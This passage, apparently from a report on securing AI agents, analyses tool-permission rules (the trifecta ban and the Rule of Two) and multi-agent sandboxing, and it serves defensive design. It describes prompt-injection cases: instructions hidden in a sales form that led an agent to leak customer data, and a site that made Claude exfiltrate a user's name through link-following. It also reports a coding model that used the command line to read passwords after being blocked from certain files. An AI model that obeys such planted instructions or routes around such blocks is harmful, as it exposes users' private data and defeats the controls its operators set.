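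| Tools on | Trifecta ban | Rule of Two | No Records with Email | Tested profiles | Joint rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0% |
| Records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0% |
| Web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0% |
| Records, Web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Records, Email | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0% |
| Web, Email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1% |
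| All three | No | With approval | No | No | 0% |

The trifecta ban and the Rule of Two look almost identical here because Email both communicates and changes state. If a tool that deletes records replaced Email, the trifecta ban would permit all eight sets, but the Rule of Two would still require approval for all three tools together.

### Classifying the tools

The table is correct only if Records contains nothing but trustworthy text, which may not be true. Willison describes an attack on Salesforce's agent in which security researchers put instructions into a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it read the instructions and leaked customer data. If outsiders can write to the records, Records supplies both private data and untrusted content. Records and Email then complete the trifecta without Web, so the ban permits six sets instead of seven.

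Web may need reclassifying too. If it fetches live pages, the address it requests can carry data to whoever runs the site. Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to addresses from the user or from search results, but also let it follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul successfully used a site that told Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. If the agent's Web tool had a similar flaw, the ban would also have to cover Records with Web, leaving five sets.

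People may also disagree about which data are sensitive. Noyan compared a language model's labels with one expert's for 60 tasks. The labels matched on about 97% of decisions about which tools a task needed, but on only 60% of ratings of data sensitivity as low, medium or high. A rule that depends on such ratings will vary with who assigns them.

A single tool can also have all three properties of the trifecta. Willison gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. A command line with internet access is worse, because it can do the work of many other tools. Google's coding program Antigravity blocked its model from opening certain protected files, so the model used the command line to read the passwords in them. Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in human roles, where rules against combining roles are useless if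 one role holds every permission for a task. A team should therefore count an unrestricted command line as having all three properties, or run it in a sandbox without private data or network access.

Even a correctly classified tool may let an agent do more than it needs to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which specific actions an agent may take. For example, an agent with permission to send email might only need to write to the customer who contacted it.

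### Sets spread across several agents

Rules applied to each agent separately can fail when agents work together. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that writes a report, and a sales agent that sends it. The sales agent may not know where the figures came from. If agents can pass text to one another, the team should apply its rules to the agents' combined set of tools.

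That would forbid many useful teams of agents, so another option is to restrict how agents communicate. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts every agent and tool in its own compartment. The kernel, the core of the operating system, allows only the connections on an approved list, whatever the agents decide. In this design, a payment needs two agents. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, can separate an agent that builds a program from one that runs it, and no agent can grant itself new permissions.

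Two agents that use the same model are a weaker safeguard than two people. Suppose a hostile message fools each agent 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools both 1% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, it fools both 10% of the time. A person considering fraud also risks exposure by a colleague, while a second copy of a model may follow the same hostile instructions. L3M requires a human to approve its reusable recipes. The human will not share the model's particular weaknesses but may still approve a recipe without reading it carefully.
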